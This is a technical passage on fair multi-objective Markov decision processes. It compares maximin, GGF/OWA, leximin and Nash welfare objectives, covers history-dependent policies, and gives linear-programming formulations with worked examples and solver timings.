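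In the worst case this may take exponential time. Perny and colleagues report that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a return vector that dominates a given one. A variant of their chain of states shows why. Suppose the process passes through m states in turn, and in state j the planner gives a reward of size bⱼ to either A or B. A deterministic policy can give each of them half of the total only if the numbers b₁, …, bₘ split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they do is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A stochastic policy can give each of them half in expectation by tossing a fair coin in every state. Perny and colleagues nevertheless report that their approach remains efficient for deterministic policies on reasonably large instances.

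### Taking turns instead of drawing lots

A planner who cannot randomise can often choose actions based on the time step instead. The alternating policy from the previous section, which returns about (3.16, 1.89, 1) when γ is 0.9, is deterministic and still gives everyone at least 1, the most that any policy can guarantee.

If γ is at least 1/2, a fixed timetable can match any mix exactly. Let y be the share of the remaining discounted time that A should get. The current period has weight 1−γ, and the later periods together have weight γ. Serving A now leaves a target of (y−(1−γ))/γ for the later periods, while serving B leaves y/γ. This target must stay between 0 and 1, so the planner can serve A if y is at least 1−γ and B if y is at most γ. When γ is at least 1/2, at least one of these conditions holds in every period.

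For example, to give A a share of 0.4 with γ=0.9, the planner can serve A whenever y is at least 0.5 and B otherwise. The timetable begins B, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, B, A, and its return vector is exactly the leximin optimum, (2.4, 2.4, 1). With γ=0.25, no timetable can give A a share of 0.4, because the first period has three quarters of the weight, so A's share is either at least 0.75 or at most 0.25.

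Timetables can also Pareto-dominate policies that are efficient among the deterministic stationary ones, so a planner who considers only deterministic stationary policies may choose a dominated one. Suppose the service gains a third action, "split", with rewards (2, 1.5, 1). Always splitting is then the only deterministic stationary policy that gives everybody something, and neither of the other two dominates it. Alternating between A and B does dominate it, because it gives A and B more and C the same.

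Taking turns requires repeated opportunities. In the chain that encodes the partition problem, each state occurs once, and the planner knows in advance everything that will have happened by then. Remembering the history therefore adds no information, so the problem stays NP-hard for history-dependent deterministic policies. But if transitions are random, a deterministic policy can base a later action on an earlier chance event, using that event in place of a coin flip.

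### Fair on average or fair in every run

Drawing lots once at the start, drawing lots in every period, and following the timetable now all have the expected return vector (2.4, 2.4, 1). If the GGF applies to expected returns, all three policies score 1.6 under the steep weights. If it applies to the returns of each run, the single draw averages only 0.97, since it always leaves someone with a return of 0. Repeated draws average about 1.53 with γ=0.9, because the draws only partly average out within a run. The timetable still scores 1.6, since all its runs are the same.

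Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, optimise the expected welfare of realised returns, because the welfare of expected returns can make a policy look fair when every episode is unfair. They illustrate this with Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns, which is zero if anyone gets nothing. One policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The random policy has the higher welfare of expected returns, although its Nash welfare is zero in every episode.

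This argument is strongest when the beneficiaries go through only one run. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) choose the same objective in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, but accept that the welfare of expected returns makes sense when the decision problem repeats. If the same beneficiaries go through many independent runs, their average returns approach the expected ones, and a bad run for A is offset by a good one later.

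The expected welfare of realised returns also gives no credit for a fair lottery. Suppose a single indivisible good must go to A or B. Each run ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an impartial welfare function scores these equally, so tossing a coin is no better than always choosing A. The welfare of expected returns is higher for the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected return of 0.5. Fan and colleagues open with a delivery company that neglects the same customers day after day. Their objective allows this if each day is a separate run and someone has to miss out. Averaging scores over runs also requires a numerical score, which leximin lacks, so the objective suits maximin and the GGF better.

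### Four maximin criteria

Zhang and Shah combine this choice with the question of whether fairness should hold for each beneficiary's total or in every period. They define four criteria for a finite horizon. The table shows them applied to ten undiscounted periods of the service, in which C always collects a total of 10.

| Criterion | Quantity to maximise | Best value without coin flips | Method |
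|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum expected utility | Smallest expected total | 10 | Linear program |
| Expected minimum utility | Average over runs of the smallest total | 10 | Bounds only |
| Greedy minimum expected utility | Smallest expected reward in each period, added up | 0 | Backward induction |
| Greedy expected minimum utility | Average of the smallest reward in each period, added up | 0 | Backward induction |

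Both criteria for totals reach 10 if the service serves A in two to seven of the ten periods. The greedy criteria give every timetable a score of 0, whether it takes turns or always serves A, because in each period someone gets nothing.

The suitable criterion depends on what the beneficiaries care about. Zhang and Shah recommend the minimum expected utility for customers of a cloud-computing service, who care about their average quality over time, not how others fare. They suggest the expected minimum utility for an assembly line, whose output in any run equals that of its slowest work cell. They propose the greedy minimum expected utility for traffic lights. Frequent light changes slow the flow, so a policy that balances only long-run totals may change the lights rarely and leave some drivers waiting a long time. For wireless networks, where users want actual bandwidth at each moment, they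 propose the greedy expected minimum.

The two greedy criteria are closer than their names suggest. Zhang and Shah define the greedy minimum expected utility by the recursion

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ minᵢ E[ rᵢ + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

The future value Vₜ₊₁ is the same for all beneficiaries, so it can be moved outside the minimum. This leaves an ordinary decision problem whose reward is the smallest expected reward in the period. If rewards depend only on the state and action, as in the service example, this is the same problem as the greedy expected minimum. Zhang and Shah also state that the greedy minimum expected utility has a deterministic optimal policy, but their recursion compares only single actions. If the expectation also covered a coin toss, the service could guarantee an expected reward of 1 in each period, and the 0 in the table would become 10.

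For any policy, the minimum expected utility is the highest of the four scores and the greedy expected minimum is the lowest, because the smallest total is never less than the sum of each period's smallest reward, and the smallest average is never less than the average of the smallest values. Zhang and Shah use the second fact to bound the expected minimum utility, for which they know of no exact polynomial-time algorithm. They solve the linear program for the minimum expected utility, and its optimal value is the upper bound. They then simulate the resulting policy and average the smallest total from each run to get the lower bound. If the bounds are close, the policy is nearly optimal for both criteria.

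### Keeping a record of past rewards

When the bounds are far apart, the planner may need a policy that responds to past events. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. What the assistant should buy now depends partly on who got their favourite last week, even if the shop and its prices are the same.

They also construct a case in which ignoring the past greatly reduces welfare. One of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The process then reaches the same state whoever won, and the planner chooses one user to leave out while everyone else gets 1. A planner who remembers the winner leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1. With a stationary policy, the planner has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves someone with 0. The expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, compared with 1 for the policy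 that uses the history. The scores below are for two users, with the minimum as the welfare function.

| Policy | Smallest expected return | Average smallest realised return |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave out the same user | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leave out the earlier winner | 1 | 1 |

If the planner can randomise, using history does not change the smallest expected return, but it doubles the average of the smallest realised return.

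Responding to the past can also lower the welfare of expected returns. In the previous section's two-step example with a random first reward, the smallest expected total is 3.5 for the planner who responds to the first reward and 5 for the one who always adds (3, 3). The ranking reverses if we take the smallest realised total in each outcome and then average, which gives 3.5 for the responsive planner and 3 for the other.

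To find the best policy of this kind, Peng and colleagues add two things to the state: the vector R of discounted rewards so far and the number of periods left, t. If W is the welfare function and T is the horizon, the optimal values satisfy

V(s,R,0) = W(R)

V(s,R,t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ·r(s,a), t−1).

The welfare function applies only once, at the end of each run, and the values at earlier steps are ordinary expectations. Two histories that lead to the same state s, accumulated rewards R and time t therefore have the same best continuation, so dynamic programming works once the state is extended to (s, R, t).

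Adding the accumulated reward vector R to the state can make the state space very large, because with discounting almost every history produces a different R. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), therefore rounds each component of R down to a multiple of some width α. With rewards between 0 and 1, this leaves about (T/α)ⁿ possible vectors, where T is the horizon and n is the number of reward components. The running time is proportional to |S|²·|A|·(T/α)ⁿ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

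Rounding in each of T periods lowers the n totals by less than nTα altogether. Peng and colleagues prove that setting α = δ/(nT) gives a policy within ε of the optimum if welfare changes by less than ε whenever the totals change by less than δ altogether. For a GGF whose weights add up to one, δ can equal ε. With ten periods and ε = 0.5, the method then needs 160,000 reward vectors for two beneficiaries, 216 million for three and about 410 billion for four.

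Fan and colleagues prove that the problem is hard in general by letting each state stand for an indivisible item and each action for the user who receives it. Maximising expected Nash welfare then means finding the best allocation of the items, since a random allocation cannot beat the best of those it draws from. This problem is APX-hard, so unless P=NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a certain constant factor of the optimum on every instance. RAVI's running time is polynomial only for a fixed number of beneficiaries, which is consistent with this result. Maximising the welfare of expected returns avoids this hardness in the same process, because a stochastic policy can divide every item among the users.

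Peng and colleagues' experiments used a much coarser grid than their theorem requires, with α=1. They simulated a taxi serving several queues of passengers on a 15×15 grid for 100 steps. With five queues, RAVI reached an average Nash welfare of 2.31, compared with 1.18 for the learning algorithm of Fan and colleagues and zero for the other baselines. For the minimum, with two queues, RAVI averaged 3.0, while a baseline that simply switched between the best policies for each queue averaged 4.1. An optimal policy could not have scored below that baseline, so RAVI's policy was evidently not optimal there.

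Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment. For each state and action, it stores a vector of estimated future returns, and it selects the action that maximises the welfare of accrued rewards plus estimated returns. In their taxi simulation, it achieved higher Nash welfare than a policy that used the same estimates but ignored accrued rewards. They explain that a taxi following a stationary policy has to drive one long loop past every pair of pick-up and drop-off points, whereas a taxi that tracks accrued rewards can serve one pair several times before moving on.

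Fan and colleagues say that the estimates converge, though not necessarily to those of an optimal policy. Their proof of convergence has a gap. It relies on a lemma that each update shrinks the distance between any two tables of estimates by at least the factor γ, which can fail when two actions have nearly equal Nash welfare. Suppose the next state offers two actions with estimated returns of (4, 1) and (2, 2.01). The second has the higher Nash welfare, about 2.005 against 2. Raising the first estimate to (4, 1.01) reverses the order, so the update now uses a vector whose first component is 4 instead of 2. A change of 0.01 in the table therefore changes the result by 2γ. The algorithm may still converge in practice.

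### What the theorems about memory compare

The 2020 stationarity lemma of Siddique and colleagues implies that, when the objective is the welfare of expected returns, no policy that uses history can do better than the best stationary stochastic policy. But in the 2026 paper on sets of fair policies, Siddique and colleagues state that some non-stationary policy achieves higher welfare than any stationary one for the same objective.

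The 2026 proposition is weaker than its wording suggests. Its inequality is only "at least as high", which holds for any process because a policy with access to history can ignore it, so the proposition is compatible with the lemma. The proof seems to show more because it assumes that a stationary policy's later actions must be chosen based only on later rewards. But "stationary" restricts what a policy can respond to, and the planner who selects the policy can still take the whole run into account.

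The example in the 2026 paper has the same problem. Two users have already received (10, 0), and the planner can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the totals score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is better, even though (5, 5) scores higher on its own. But every run in the example reaches this state with (10, 0), so a stationary policy that always adds (0, 10) there is optimal without any record of past rewards. The example shows that a planner should count past rewards, but not that the policy has to remember them.

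If the planner may not randomise, keeping a record can strictly improve the welfare of expected returns, as turn-taking in the service shows. This could explain part of the advantage the 2026 paper reports for its record-keeping algorithm, since the stationary algorithm it is compared with also chooses actions deterministically. Keeping a record can also strictly improve the expected welfare of realised returns, even over stationary policies that randomise, as the example with n users shows. The 2020 lemma does not cover either comparison.

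In their 2026 paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues confuse the two objectives. They set out to maximise the welfare of expected returns and reject Fan and colleagues' objective, the expected welfare of realised returns. They add the accrued rewards R to the state and train the policy on W(R+r)−W(R), the amount by which each new reward r raises welfare. Over a run, these increases add up to the welfare of the final total minus a constant. Their expected sum is therefore the expected welfare of realised returns, minus the same constant. The paper's theorem states this equation correctly, but Siddique and colleagues wrongly conclude that maximising the sum also maximises the welfare of expected returns.

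That conclusion holds if each policy delivers the same returns on every run, but it can fail otherwise. In the random two-step example with weights of (0.8, 0.2), the policy that responds to the past earns 3.9 in payments, while always adding (3, 3) earns 3.8. The order reverses when the policies are ranked by the welfare of their expected returns, which is 3.9 for the first and 5 for the second.

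## Linear programs for ordered weighted averages

The flow constraints describe every stationary policy, and each return Vᵢ is linear in the visits x(s,a). But an OWA sorts the returns before weighting them, which makes the score non-linear, so a linear programming solver cannot solve the problem in this form.

### Why the weights have to decrease

The smallest return needs no sorting, because the maximin program only has to maximise r subject to r ≤ Vᵢ for every beneficiary i. To find the second-smallest return, the program has to ignore one of these constraints and must choose which. Ogryczak and Śliwiński describe a method of Yager's that makes this choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1:

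rₖ ≤ Vᵢ + M·zₖᵢ for every i, with Σᵢ zₖᵢ ≤ k−1.

M is a constant larger than any possible difference between two returns, so setting zₖᵢ to 1 switches off the constraint for beneficiary i. For each rₖ, the program can switch off k−1 constraints. The optimal choice is to switch off those of the k−1 poorest beneficiaries, which lets rₖ rise to the k-th smallest return. Maximising w₁·r₁ + … + wₙ·rₙ therefore gives the best OWA for any nonnegative weights. The program needs about n² integer variables, which can make the solving time exponential.

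For some weights, no single linear program can do this. In the recurring example, the service has returns (6x, 4−4x, 1). With weights (0, 1, 0), which count only the middle return, the score is 1 for every x up to 1/6, rises to 2.4 at x=0.4, falls back to 1 at x=0.75 and stays there. A linear program that maximises can only represent a concave score, and a concave score cannot be flat and then rise. At x=0.1, no small change improves the score, although x=0.4 is far better.

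If the weights decrease from the worst off to the best off, the score is a GGF, which is concave and which we can maximise with linear programming. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (2023) proves the corresponding result for costs, that minimising an OWA over a linear program takes polynomial time if the weights do not increase from the largest cost to the smallest.

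Ogryczak and Olender (2012), in *On MILP Models for the OWA Optimization*, measured how the order of the weights affects solution time when placing facilities to minimise an OWA of the clients' costs. With ten clients, Yager's integer model took about eleven times as long for the weights 1, 2, …, 10 as for the same weights in decreasing order. They also compared it with a linear model of the sorting, which works only for decreasing weights. Even with redundant constraints added to speed it up, the integer model took about 15 times as long as the linear one with 12 clients and about 30 times as long with 15. The linear model is therefore the better choice for decreasing weights, although Yager's model also gives the right answer.

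### One constraint for each permutation

The simplest linear program comes straight from the definition of the GGF as the smallest weighted sum over all permutations σ of the weights:

maximise z subject to z ≤ w_σ(1)·V₁ + … + w_σ(n)·Vₙ for every σ,

together with the flow constraints. The variable z rises until it meets the smallest of the sums, which is the GGF. The program has n! of these constraints, but only a few of them usually affect the answer, and Ogryczak and Śliwiński generate them as the solver needs them. The planner starts with one permutation, solves the program and sorts the resulting returns. Giving the largest weight to the smallest return, and so on, yields the permutation with the smallest sum at those returns. If that sum is below z, the planner adds its constraint and solves again. If not, every other permutation's constraint holds as well, and the solution is optimal.

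The table shows the steps of this procedure for the service with the steep weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). The procedure starts with the order of the returns when the service always serves A, which leaves B worst off, then C, then A.

| Round | Solution x | Value of z | GGF at x | Order to add, worst off first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.57 | 0.86 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.60 | C, A, B |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 1.56 | C, B, A |
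| 4 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.60 | none |

Four of the six permutations are enough, because the other two rank C as best off, which never happens. In round 2, A and B have equal returns, so the planner could have added the permutation C, B, A first. Each z is an upper bound on the optimum, because the program still lacks some constraints, and each GGF is a lower bound, because some policy achieves it. After round 2, the optimum must lie between 1.6 and 2.

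The last two constraints added, z ≤ (8+8x)/7 and z ≤ (12−2x)/7, prove that 1.6 is optimal. Adding one fifth of the first to four fifths of the second gives z ≤ 1.6 for every x. Solvers report these multipliers, 1/5 and 4/5, as dual variables. Averaging the two constraints' weights in the same proportions gives fixed weights of 1.2/7 for A, 1.8/7 for B and 4/7 for C. Because A's weight is two thirds of B's, all mixes of the two actions have the same weighted total.

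### Adding up the smallest returns

Ogryczak and Śliwiński's second program, the deviational model, avoids permutations by using the Lorenz components L₁, …, Lₙ, where Lₖ is the sum of the k smallest returns. With cₖ = wₖ − wₖ₊₁ for k < n, and cₙ = wₙ, the GGF equals c₁·L₁ + … + cₙ·Lₙ. The planner then needs a linear expression for each Lₖ.

The sum of the k smallest returns is the minimum of a₁·V₁ + … + aₙ·Vₙ over fractions aᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to k, which puts a weight of 1 on each of those returns. This minimisation does not work inside the larger program. The returns are also variables there, so aᵢ·Vᵢ is a product of two variables and the program is no longer linear. The larger program also maximises, so its solution would use the fractions that make the sum as large as possible.

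Linear programming duality solves both problems. Every minimisation of this kind has a partner, its dual, which is a maximisation with the same optimal value. In this case the dual is

Lₖ = max of k·tₖ − Σᵢ gᵢₖ subject to gᵢₖ ≥ tₖ − Vᵢ and gᵢₖ ≥ 0.

The variable tₖ is a threshold, and gᵢₖ is the gap by which beneficiary i's return falls below it. Raising the threshold by one unit adds k to the value and subtracts one for each beneficiary below the threshold. This increases the value while fewer than k beneficiaries are below, so the k-th smallest return is an optimal threshold. At that threshold, k·tₖ minus the sum of the gaps equals the sum of the k smallest returns. For returns of (2.4, 2.4, 1) and k=2, a threshold of 2.4 gives 4.8 − 1.4 = 3.4, which equals 1 + 2.4. A threshold of 2 gives 3, and a threshold of 3 gives 2.8.

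Since both levels now maximise, they combine into one program:

maximise Σₖ cₖ·(k·tₖ − Σᵢ gᵢₖ)

subject to gᵢₖ ≥ tₖ − Vᵢ and gᵢₖ ≥ 0 for all i and k, and to the flow constraints. The table shows the program's variables at two values of x in the service example. The coefficients c are (2/7, 1/7, 1/7) for the steep weights and (0.05, 0.10, 0.25) for the flat weights (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

| | x = 0.4 | x = 0.75 |
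|---|---|---|
| Returns of A, B and C | (2.4, 2.4, 1) | (4.5, 1, 1) |
| Thresholds t₁, t₂, t₃ | 1, 2.4, 2.4 | 1, 1, 4.5 |
| Total gap below each threshold | 0, 1.4, 1.4 | 0, 0, 7 |
| Lorenz totals L₁, L₂, L₃ | (1, 3.4, 5.8) | (1, 2, 6.5) |
| Objective, steep weights | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Objective, flat weights | 1.84 | 1.875 |

The program's optimum is x=0.4 with the steep weights and x=0.75 with the flat ones, as before. Between these points L₁ stays at 1, and each increase of 0.1 in x lowers L₂ by 0.4 and raises L₃ by 0.2. Increasing x therefore improves the objective only if c₃ is more than twice c₂, which is true only of the flat weights.

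The model adds n thresholds, n² gaps and n² constraints. If two neighbouring weights are equal, the corresponding cₖ is zero, and the planner can drop the k-th threshold along with its gaps and their constraints. The same model can compute leximin if the planner maximises the Lorenz totals one after another instead of adding them up.

### Matching weights to beneficiaries

Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) use a third program in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*. They study systems such as a group of machines that deteriorate independently but share a limited repair budget, with each machine as a beneficiary. They treat the GGF as an assignment problem. Let Qᵢⱼ be the fraction of weight i that goes to beneficiary j. The GGF is the minimum of Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ·Qᵢⱼ·Vⱼ over all Q in which the fractions of each weight add up to 1 and the fractions each beneficiary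 receives also add up to 1. Allowing fractions does not lower the minimum, because the corners of this set are the permutations and a linear function on the set always has a minimum at a corner.

The dual of the assignment problem is again a maximisation, which fits into the larger program:

maximise λ₁ + … + λₙ + ν₁ + … + νₙ

subject to λᵢ + νⱼ ≤ wᵢ·Vⱼ for all i and j, and to the flow constraints. The weights are constants, so the right-hand side is linear in the visits. To see that the objective cannot exceed the GGF, take any permutation, which pairs each weight with one beneficiary, and add up the n constraints for those pairs. The left side is the whole objective, and the right side is the weighted sum for that permutation. The objective is therefore at most the smallest such sum, and duality guarantees that it can reach it. In the service example with steep weights and x=0.4, λ = (4,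 2, −0.4)/7 and ν = (2.8, 2.8, 0)/7 satisfy all nine constraints and add up to 1.6.

The next table gives the number of variables and constraints that each program adds to the flow constraints. It excludes the conditions gᵢₖ ≥ 0, which solvers handle with almost no extra computation.

| Beneficiaries | All permutations | Deviational model | Assignment dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 variable, 6 constraints | 12 variables, 9 constraints | 6 variables, 9 constraints |
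| 10 | 1 variable, 3,628,800 constraints | 110 variables, 100 constraints | 20 variables, 100 constraints |
| 100 | 1 variable, about 10¹⁵⁸ constraints | 10,100 variables, 10,000 constraints | 200 variables, 10,000 constraints |

These counts assume that the planner writes out each return in full wherever it occurs. In a large decision process, it may be better to keep V₁, …, Vₙ as separate variables with one defining equation each, so that the program contains each reward once instead of n times.

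The three programs also fail in different ways when the weights are not in decreasing order. The permutation and assignment programs optimise the GGF with the weights rearranged into decreasing order, without any warning, because the minimum over all permutations does not depend on the order of the weights. In the deviational model, a rise in the weights makes some cₖ negative, and lowering tₖ then raises the objective without limit. The solver reports that the problem is unbounded, which at least alerts the planner to the mistake.

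### Solver times

In 2003, Ogryczak and Śliwiński compared the permutation program with the deviational model on random portfolio problems. In these problems, an investor divides a sum among several securities, each with a known return in every scenario, and maximises a GGF of the portfolio's returns across scenarios. The scenarios correspond to the beneficiaries. Ogryczak and Śliwiński drew each security's maximum return from 5 to 15 per cent, and its return in each scenario from between minus three quarters of that maximum and the maximum itself. They solved 20 problems of each size with CPLEX on a 200 MHz Pentium and stopped any run that reached 500 seconds.

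They solved the deviational model both directly and in its dual form. The dual form suits the simplex method, whose running time depends mainly on the number of constraints. In the dual, the n² constraints on the gaps become variables, and the n² gaps become simple upper bounds on those variables, which leaves only two constraints per scenario and one per security. The table gives some of the average times in seconds.

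| Scenarios | Securities | Permutations, generated as needed | Deviational, direct | Deviational, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 200 | 28.70 | 23.60 | 16.80 |
| 60 | 200 | 73.80 (3 of 20 failed) | 139.25 | 65.25 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.30 | all timed out | 49.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 60.80 (2 of 20 failed) | all timed out | 278.80 |

Despite its n! constraints, the permutation program was much faster with many scenarios and few securities. It solved problems with 300 scenarios and 20 securities in about 17 seconds, whereas the dual deviational model timed out on every problem with 200 scenarios. As the number of securities grew, the permutation program slowed more and began to fail because of time limits or numerical difficulties. The deviational model's times varied little between problems of the same size, and Ogryczak and Śliwiński noticed no numerical failures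 with it.

A decision process usually has a variable for every state and action but only a few beneficiaries, so it resembles the problems on which the deviational model did better. The comparison is loose, though, because the portfolio problem has only one constraint besides those for the GGF, while a decision process has a flow constraint for every state.

The earlier solution times are now out of date. Ogryczak and Śliwiński later ran similar tests in *Decision Support under Risk by Optimization of Scenario Importance Weighted OWA Aggregations*, using a 1.8 GHz computer and a newer version of CPLEX. For 100 scenarios and 100 securities, the deviational model took 41.8 seconds directly and 6.7 seconds in its dual form. With 400 scenarios and 50 securities, the dual form took 82.2 seconds when there were as many weights as scenarios, but 0.2 seconds with three weights, each covering a third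 of the ranked outcomes. A planner with hundreds of beneficiaries can therefore greatly reduce solution time by using a few broad weight levels.

For decision processes, the GGF may account for only a small part of the program. Tu and colleagues solved the assignment form for up to seven machines with three states each. The planner could replace one machine per period. With seven machines, the program had 17,510 variables and 2,236 constraints, but the GGF contributed only 14 of the variables and 49 of the constraints. The rest came from the machines' 2,187 joint states. The computation took 864 seconds, including 712 to prepare the data and build the program and 138 to solve it.

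### Measuring regret instead of return

All of these programs compare the beneficiaries' returns directly, which can be awkward when some beneficiaries could never receive much. In the service example, many different mixes tie under maximin because C's return is fixed at 1. In 2011, Ogryczak and colleagues instead used regrets, which compare each beneficiary's return with the best that beneficiary could get. The planner first finds the best possible return Vᵢ* for each beneficiary by solving an ordinary single-reward problem, then minimises an OWA of the regrets Rᵢ = Vᵢ* − Vᵢ that gives the largest regret the most weight.

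Vᵢ* is a constant, so regrets are linear in the visits, and a linear program can again replace the sorting. The deviational model only needs its signs reversed:

minimise Σₖ cₖ·(k·tₖ + Σᵢ gᵢₖ) subject to gᵢₖ ≥ Rᵢ − tₖ and gᵢₖ ≥ 0.

In the service, the best possible returns are 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so the regrets are (6−6x, 4x, 0). Setting x=0.6 minimizes the largest regret, leaving A and B each 2.4 below their best returns. The steep weights select the same policy. The flat weights select x=1, where B gets nothing.

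| What the OWA applies to | Steep weights | Flat weights |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | x=0.4, returns (2.4, 2.4, 1) | x=0.75, returns (4.5, 1, 1) |
| Regrets | x=0.6, returns (3.6, 1.6, 1) | x=1, returns (6, 0, 1) |

Both regret solutions favour A more than the corresponding return solutions do, because A's possible regret is the largest. C has no regret under any policy, so it always gets the smallest weight, even when its return is the lowest of the three.

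Regrets remove differences in level between beneficiaries. If B also received a fixed income of 10 per period from elsewhere, B's best and actual returns would both rise by 10, and B's regret would stay the same. Regrets still depend on units, because measuring A's rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies A's regret by 100. A planner can correct for units by dividing each regret by the difference between that beneficiary's best and worst possible returns. In the service, this turns A's regret into 1−x and B's into x, so the largest regret is smallest at x=0.5.

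In 2013, Ogryczak and colleagues applied a weighted OWA to shortfalls from a reference point. A weighted OWA gives importance weights to specific beneficiaries as well as weights to ranks. A beneficiary with twice the importance of the others counts roughly as two people with the same shortfall, which is useful when beneficiaries are groups of different sizes. The linear program hardly changes, since each gap gᵢₖ is just multiplied by the importance of beneficiary i. Ogryczak and colleagues illustrated the method on the navigation of an autonomous agent and on inventory management, and reported that it was feasible for both.

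Using regrets assumes that it is fair to judge what beneficiaries receive against the most they could have received at everyone else's expense. It also makes the result depend on actions that the optimal policy never uses. Suppose the service gains a third action with rewards (8, −10, 1), which helps A a little and harms B a great deal. A's best possible return rises from 6 to 8, which adds 2 to A's regret under every policy. With the steep weights, the optimum moves from x=0.6 to x=0.8, and B's return drops from 1.6 to 0.8, although the optimal policy never uses the new action. The optimum for an OWA of returns with the same weights stays at x=0.4.

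### Covering the Lorenz-optimal policies without choosing weights

A planner may have no basis for choosing weights or a reference point. Perny and Weng observe in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* that most studies of multiobjective problems try to find all the Pareto-optimal solutions. Perny and colleagues look for a smaller set, the Lorenz-optimal policies, and approximate it because even this set can be exponentially large or infinite.

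Their approximation is a list of policies called an ε-covering. For every Lorenz-optimal policy, the list must contain a policy whose Lorenz totals, multiplied by 1+ε, are all at least as high as that policy's. In the service, the Lorenz-optimal policies are those with x from 0.4 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the policies x=0.4 and x=0.7 cover all of them. For example, the Lorenz vector at x=0.7 is (1, 2.2, 6.4), and multiplying it by 1.1 gives (1.1, 2.42, 7.04). This is higher in every component than (0, 1, 7), the Lorenz vector of always serving A.

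Such a list also helps a planner who chooses weights later. A GGF is a sum of Lorenz totals with nonnegative coefficients, so for any decreasing weights some policy on the list scores at least 1/(1+ε) of the optimum. With the flat weights, for example, x=0.7 scores 1.87, and the optimum is 1.875.

To construct a covering, Perny and colleagues divide the space of Lorenz vectors into cells whose boundaries are powers of 1+ε. Two vectors in the same cell differ by a factor of at most 1+ε in each component, so one policy per occupied cell is enough. To look for policies above given lower bounds η₁, …, ηₙ₋₁, they solve the program

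maximise V₁ + … + Vₙ subject to k·tₖ − Σᵢ gᵢₖ ≥ ηₖ for k = 1, …, n−1,

with the same constraints on thresholds and gaps as in the deviational model, plus the flow constraints. For any threshold and any admissible gaps, k·tₖ − Σᵢ gᵢₖ is at most Lₖ, so requiring it to reach ηₖ guarantees that Lₖ does too. The policy that the program finds usually covers many neighbouring cells, and the search can skip those.

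For a fixed number of beneficiaries, the size of the covering and the time to find it are polynomial in the number of states, the size of the rewards and 1/ε. Both may grow exponentially with the number of beneficiaries. The grid requires positive returns because it is logarithmic. Perny and colleagues count 186,935 cells in the grid for three beneficiaries, returns of up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 10 per cent. A similar grid for Pareto-optimal vectors has 941,192 cells.

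The saving was much larger in their experiments. They generated random processes with 50 states, five actions and three beneficiaries, and compared the direct search with a two-stage method that first covers the Pareto-optimal vectors and then discards those that are not Lorenz-optimal. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, the direct search took 5.4 seconds on average and the two-stage method 265.7. At 20 per cent, the times were 4.2 and 101.7 seconds.

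They also tested the altered chain of states in which the number of Lorenz-optimal vectors from deterministic policies grows exponentially. With N=30 there are more than 500 million of these vectors, and the direct search covered them with 17 policies at a 5 per cent tolerance and with five at 20 per cent. So few policies are enough partly because of the chain itself. The largest total return is only about 1.2 times that of the most equal policy, so at a 20 per cent tolerance that policy alone covers all the others.

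With two beneficiaries, a greedy method finds the shortest possible list. It starts at one end of the Lorenz-optimal set and selects the policy furthest along that still covers the end point. It then moves to the first policy that this choice does not cover and repeats, solving about two linear programs for each policy on the list. In the chain, this reduced the 17 policies to four and the five to one. Perny and colleagues knew of no procedure for constructing a smallest covering for more than two beneficiaries.

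## Computing leximin exactly

No single score can reproduce the leximin order in general, so a planner who wants the leximin optimum usually solves several linear programs in sequence, each preserving the guarantees from the earlier ones. The planner does not have to choose any weights.

### Raising the worst off one level at a time

The usual method starts with the maximin program. Suppose its value is r. Some beneficiaries are then blocked, which means that no policy can give them more than r while everyone else still gets at least r. The planner fixes the guarantee of each blocked beneficiary at r and solves the program again for the others:

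maximise r subject to r ≤ Vᵢ for every i not yet fixed, and Vⱼ ≥ tⱼ for every j already fixed,

together with the flow constraints. Here tⱼ is the level at which the planner fixed beneficiary j. The process continues until everyone has a fixed level. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, call it the progressive filling algorithm, and Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, note that researchers have proposed it independently many times.

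Every stage has at least one blocked beneficiary, because the achievable set is convex. Suppose each remaining beneficiary could rise above r under some policy that keeps everyone else's guarantees. Averaging the occupancy measures of those policies would raise all the remaining beneficiaries above r at once, so r would not have been the maximum. The method therefore needs at most n stages for n beneficiaries. Each stage adds only one constraint per beneficiary to the flow constraints.

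In the recurring example, with returns (6x, 4−4x, 1), the first stage gives r=1. Only C is blocked, since A could get up to 4.5 and B up to 3.33 without anyone falling below 1. The second stage raises A and B together to 2.4, where neither can gain without the other losing. This gives the leximin optimum, (2.4, 2.4, 1).

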